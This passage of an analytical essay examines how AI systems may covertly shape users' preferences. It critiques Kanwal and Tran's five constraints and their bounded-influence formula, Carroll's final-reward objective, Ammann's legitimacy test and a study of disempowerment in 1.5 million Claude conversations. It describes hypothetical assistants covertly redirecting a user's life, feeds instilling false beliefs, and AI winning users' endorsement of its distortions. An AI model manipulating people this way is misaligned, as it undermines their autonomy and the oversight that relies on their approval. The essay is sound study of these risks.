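The rule in the bottom row is the best of these because it matches what most people would say about all four cases, but small changes to the cases make it give the wrong verdict. It would rule out openly persuading Ruth to row, yet allow covertly pushing her toward a preference she was already developing. It would also allow a tutor to make Leila love mathematics by quietly making her ashamed of everything else she enjoyed, unless the list counted that loss.

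The floor also gives developers a duty they may perform badly. A feed that detects Victor's debts could stop showing him casino videos and show him where to get help. If developers instead used the feed to try to lift him above the floor by changing what he wants, they would be doing to him what the assistant did to Ruth, though for a better reason.

### The five constraints of Constructive Alignment

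Kanwal and Tran combine the standards in another way. Their AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, which covers objective flourishing as well as the satisfaction of her preferences. While doing so, it has to respect five constraints:

- Inner coherence: conflict between her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she is not too dissatisfied with how things went.
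- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors that feed into her preferences are not expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it protects her power to shape her own future.

Bounded influence is where the natural-shift standard comes in. Kanwal and Tran define the gap at time t as

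Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] ),

where θₜ is the person's preferences at that time, π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, E is an average over possible outcomes and d is a measure of distance. They then limit both the total and each step:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ for every t.

If Leila's tutor moves her liking for mathematics away from the baseline by half a point a month, the gap is 0.5 after one month and 5 after ten, and the ten monthly gaps add up to 27.5. Kanwal and Tran intend δₘₐₓ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap. If δₘₐₓ is 2, the tutor breaks the rule in the fifth month, when the gap reaches 2.5, even though the gap has never grown by more than half a point in a month. To limit speed, the formula would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

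The total has a similar problem, because a lasting change uses up more of the budget every month. Suppose B is 50 and the tutor stops teaching Leila after ten months, but her love of mathematics lasts. Each further month adds 5, so the total passes 50 in the fifteenth month. The formula therefore treats a lasting love as a larger influence than a passing craze. That makes sense for Bob, whose conspiracy theories do more harm the longer he holds them, but education should be judged the opposite way.

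The result also depends on the baseline policy, π₀. Kanwal and Tran call the choice of baseline an open research question, as they do the choices of distance measure and limits. If Leila's baseline is an inspiring human teacher who would have brought her to 5, her gap is only 1 and the AI tutor passes easily. If Ruth's baseline is life without the assistant, her gap is still 5 and the assistant fails. These are the right results, but they come from choosing a different baseline for each person. Whoever chose those baselines had already decided that teachers may awaken new interests and that assistants shouldn't covertly redirect people's lives.

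Bob's feed directly violates epistemic integrity because it gives him many false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran apply epistemic integrity to factual errors but not to moral disagreements, which keeps it from being used to correct people's values. Empowerment might protect Victor, whose debts are limiting his options. But it applies most strongly when the AI's estimate of what he wants is uncertain, and a year of data on his nightly gambling may leave little uncertainty.

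Nearly all of these criteria fail to flag Ruth's case. Her assistant did not lie to her. Her goals and her sense of who she is changed together, so she feels little inner conflict. She has as many options as before, and she is content. Only bounded influence would rule out what her assistant did, and with the same baseline and budget it would also rule out what Leila's tutor did.

### Why later approval is a weak constraint

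Reflective endorsement, which depends on what the person herself thinks when she looks back, probably doesn't distinguish Leila from Ruth under Kanwal and Tran's formula. The formula uses the person's judgment at the end of the period, when Leila and Ruth will probably both be glad of the change. Bob may be glad too, since he thinks the feed opened his eyes.

Training an AI on this judgment would be worse than using it in an audit. Carroll and colleagues analyse a "final reward" objective, which scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with. With the scores in their version of Bob's story, converting him scores 100 after a single step and leaving him alone scores 10, whereas under the real-time reward, converting him scores higher only over more than two steps. They call this "carte blanche" for influence. They also argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback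 resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them.

Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require approval over a window of time. This would help with a passing enthusiasm, but not in Ruth's case, because she will still be content next year. The ParetoUD objective avoids relying on the final self by giving every possible self a veto, but this forbids much that is useful.

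### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If we can't tell what happened to Ruth from the preferences she ended up with or from her approval of them, we have to look at the process that changed them. In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. A developer can therefore fail by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Leila bored with mathematics to avoid changing her preferences could also be at fault.

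Ammann's provisional test of legitimacy is how much the person directs the change herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps listening until he loves jazz. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so any objection to Elsa's change has to be about how she acquired it. A person whose recommender system keeps showing him jazz videos until he is obsessed falls between the two.

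This test gives the same result for Ruth whether or not she would have taken up rowing anyway, because she didn't know about the process and so couldn't redirect it. Leila could have closed the tutor at any time, and she did the work that made her love the subject. Bob is a mixed case, since he chose to keep watching but the feed selected what he was offered. The test also applies to Victor, because a compulsion weakens his ability to stop, whatever caused it.

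A legitimate process can still lead to a terrible outcome. If Victor had calmly decided to stake his house on a roulette system, he would have directed the change himself and still lost the house. The ability to stop also isn't always necessary. Odysseus gave it up when he had himself tied to the mast, and most people think he acted sensibly. Self-direction comes in degrees, and nobody has said how much is enough.

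*Moral Change or Noise?* notes that an AI could give more weight to some of a person's answers if her views had legitimately developed, or use methods that tolerate random error if they had merely fluctuated. Designers would still need to determine which had happened, and neither technique does that.

### What turned up in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to make this kind of distinction in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

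One of their examples is a man deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. He knows the facts and senses that the forest matters, but while talking to an AI he comes under unconscious pressure to put economic needs first, which would distort his value judgment. He can still think about forests, but their definition concerns what happened to him rather than what he is capable of. It could therefore cover Ruth, whose abilities are also intact.

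A transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, so the study mostly measures potential. For value judgments, this means that a user hands moral questions over to the AI, which creates an opening for the AI's values to replace hers. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened:

| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
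| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but they average over a lot of harmless use. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day.

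The rule that the researchers gave the classifier explains the zero for value judgments. The classifier could record a distortion only if the user had adopted a value from the AI and later regretted it, felt uncomfortable about it or disowned it because of the AI's influence. If she had thought the AI's view over and felt that it truly represented her own values, the classifier was to treat her change of position as genuine moral learning. The instructions contrast a user who says "I've decided" with one who says "you convinced me". In unclear cases the classifier had to answer "unknown".

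This cautious rule keeps a company's researchers from treating every change of mind as damage. But it can't detect a distortion that succeeds completely. Ruth has no regrets, so the rule would not count her. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could count a user only if she expressed regret before that conversation ended. They warn that finding no cases doesn't show there were none, and compare the problem to that of people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

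The rule for beliefs, by contrast, did not require regret. A case counted if the AI had led the user to adopt a false belief or hold one more firmly. Most of the people in these cases went on believing, and some had cut off relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. If Sharma and colleagues had required regret here too, they would have excluded most of these cases. They could identify people who endorsed their own distorted beliefs only because they could check those beliefs against the facts. An auditor who wants a similar check for values has to use a list of goods, an account of legitimate process, or both.

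### Whether an AI can produce the endorsement

The people who kept their false beliefs are good evidence that an AI can help lead users to endorse its effects on them, at least its effects on their beliefs. User ratings also support this. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's guidance against their values, but the researchers identified those cases partly by users' regret, so low ratings are to be expected.

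Ordinary training doesn't reliably remove the problem either. Sharma and colleagues used prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and, from as many as 32 replies to each, selected the one that a model scored highest for being helpful, honest and harmless. The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same.

Endorsement can still be evidence that a change was good, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often people would endorse a bad change. Suppose an auditor thinks a change is equally likely to be good or bad. If 95% of people endorse good changes and 90% endorse bad ones, a person's endorsement raises the chance that the change was good only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that, before asking, the auditor shows people how the AI changed them and gives them some weeks away from it, and that 90% then endorse good changes but only 30% endorse bad ones. An endorsement now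 raises the chance from 50% to 75%.

The figures are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones. They could randomly assign volunteers, with their consent, to assistants that nudge them toward different harmless hobbies, such as running or drawing. If nearly everyone was glad of their assigned hobby, gladness would be a poor guide to whether the assistant had served them well. The researchers could then test whether gladness became a better guide after volunteers were told about the nudge and took a break from the assistant.

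Regret is often more informative than approval. With the initial figures, 5% of people reject good changes and 10% reject bad ones, so a rejection raises the chance that the change was bad to 67%. If an AI had every opportunity to win someone over and failed, it has probably done something she has reason to mind. This supports using the disempowerment study's rule to find some real cases, but not to count them all.

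Disclosure could also let people endorse a preference while rejecting the way it arose, which a single thumbs-up can't express. If Ruth read a year of her assistant's messages with the warm and flat replies marked, she might be furious about how it had treated her and still go rowing the next morning. Nobody would then have a good reason to push her back to the viola, but the company would still be accountable for the assistant's behavior that year.
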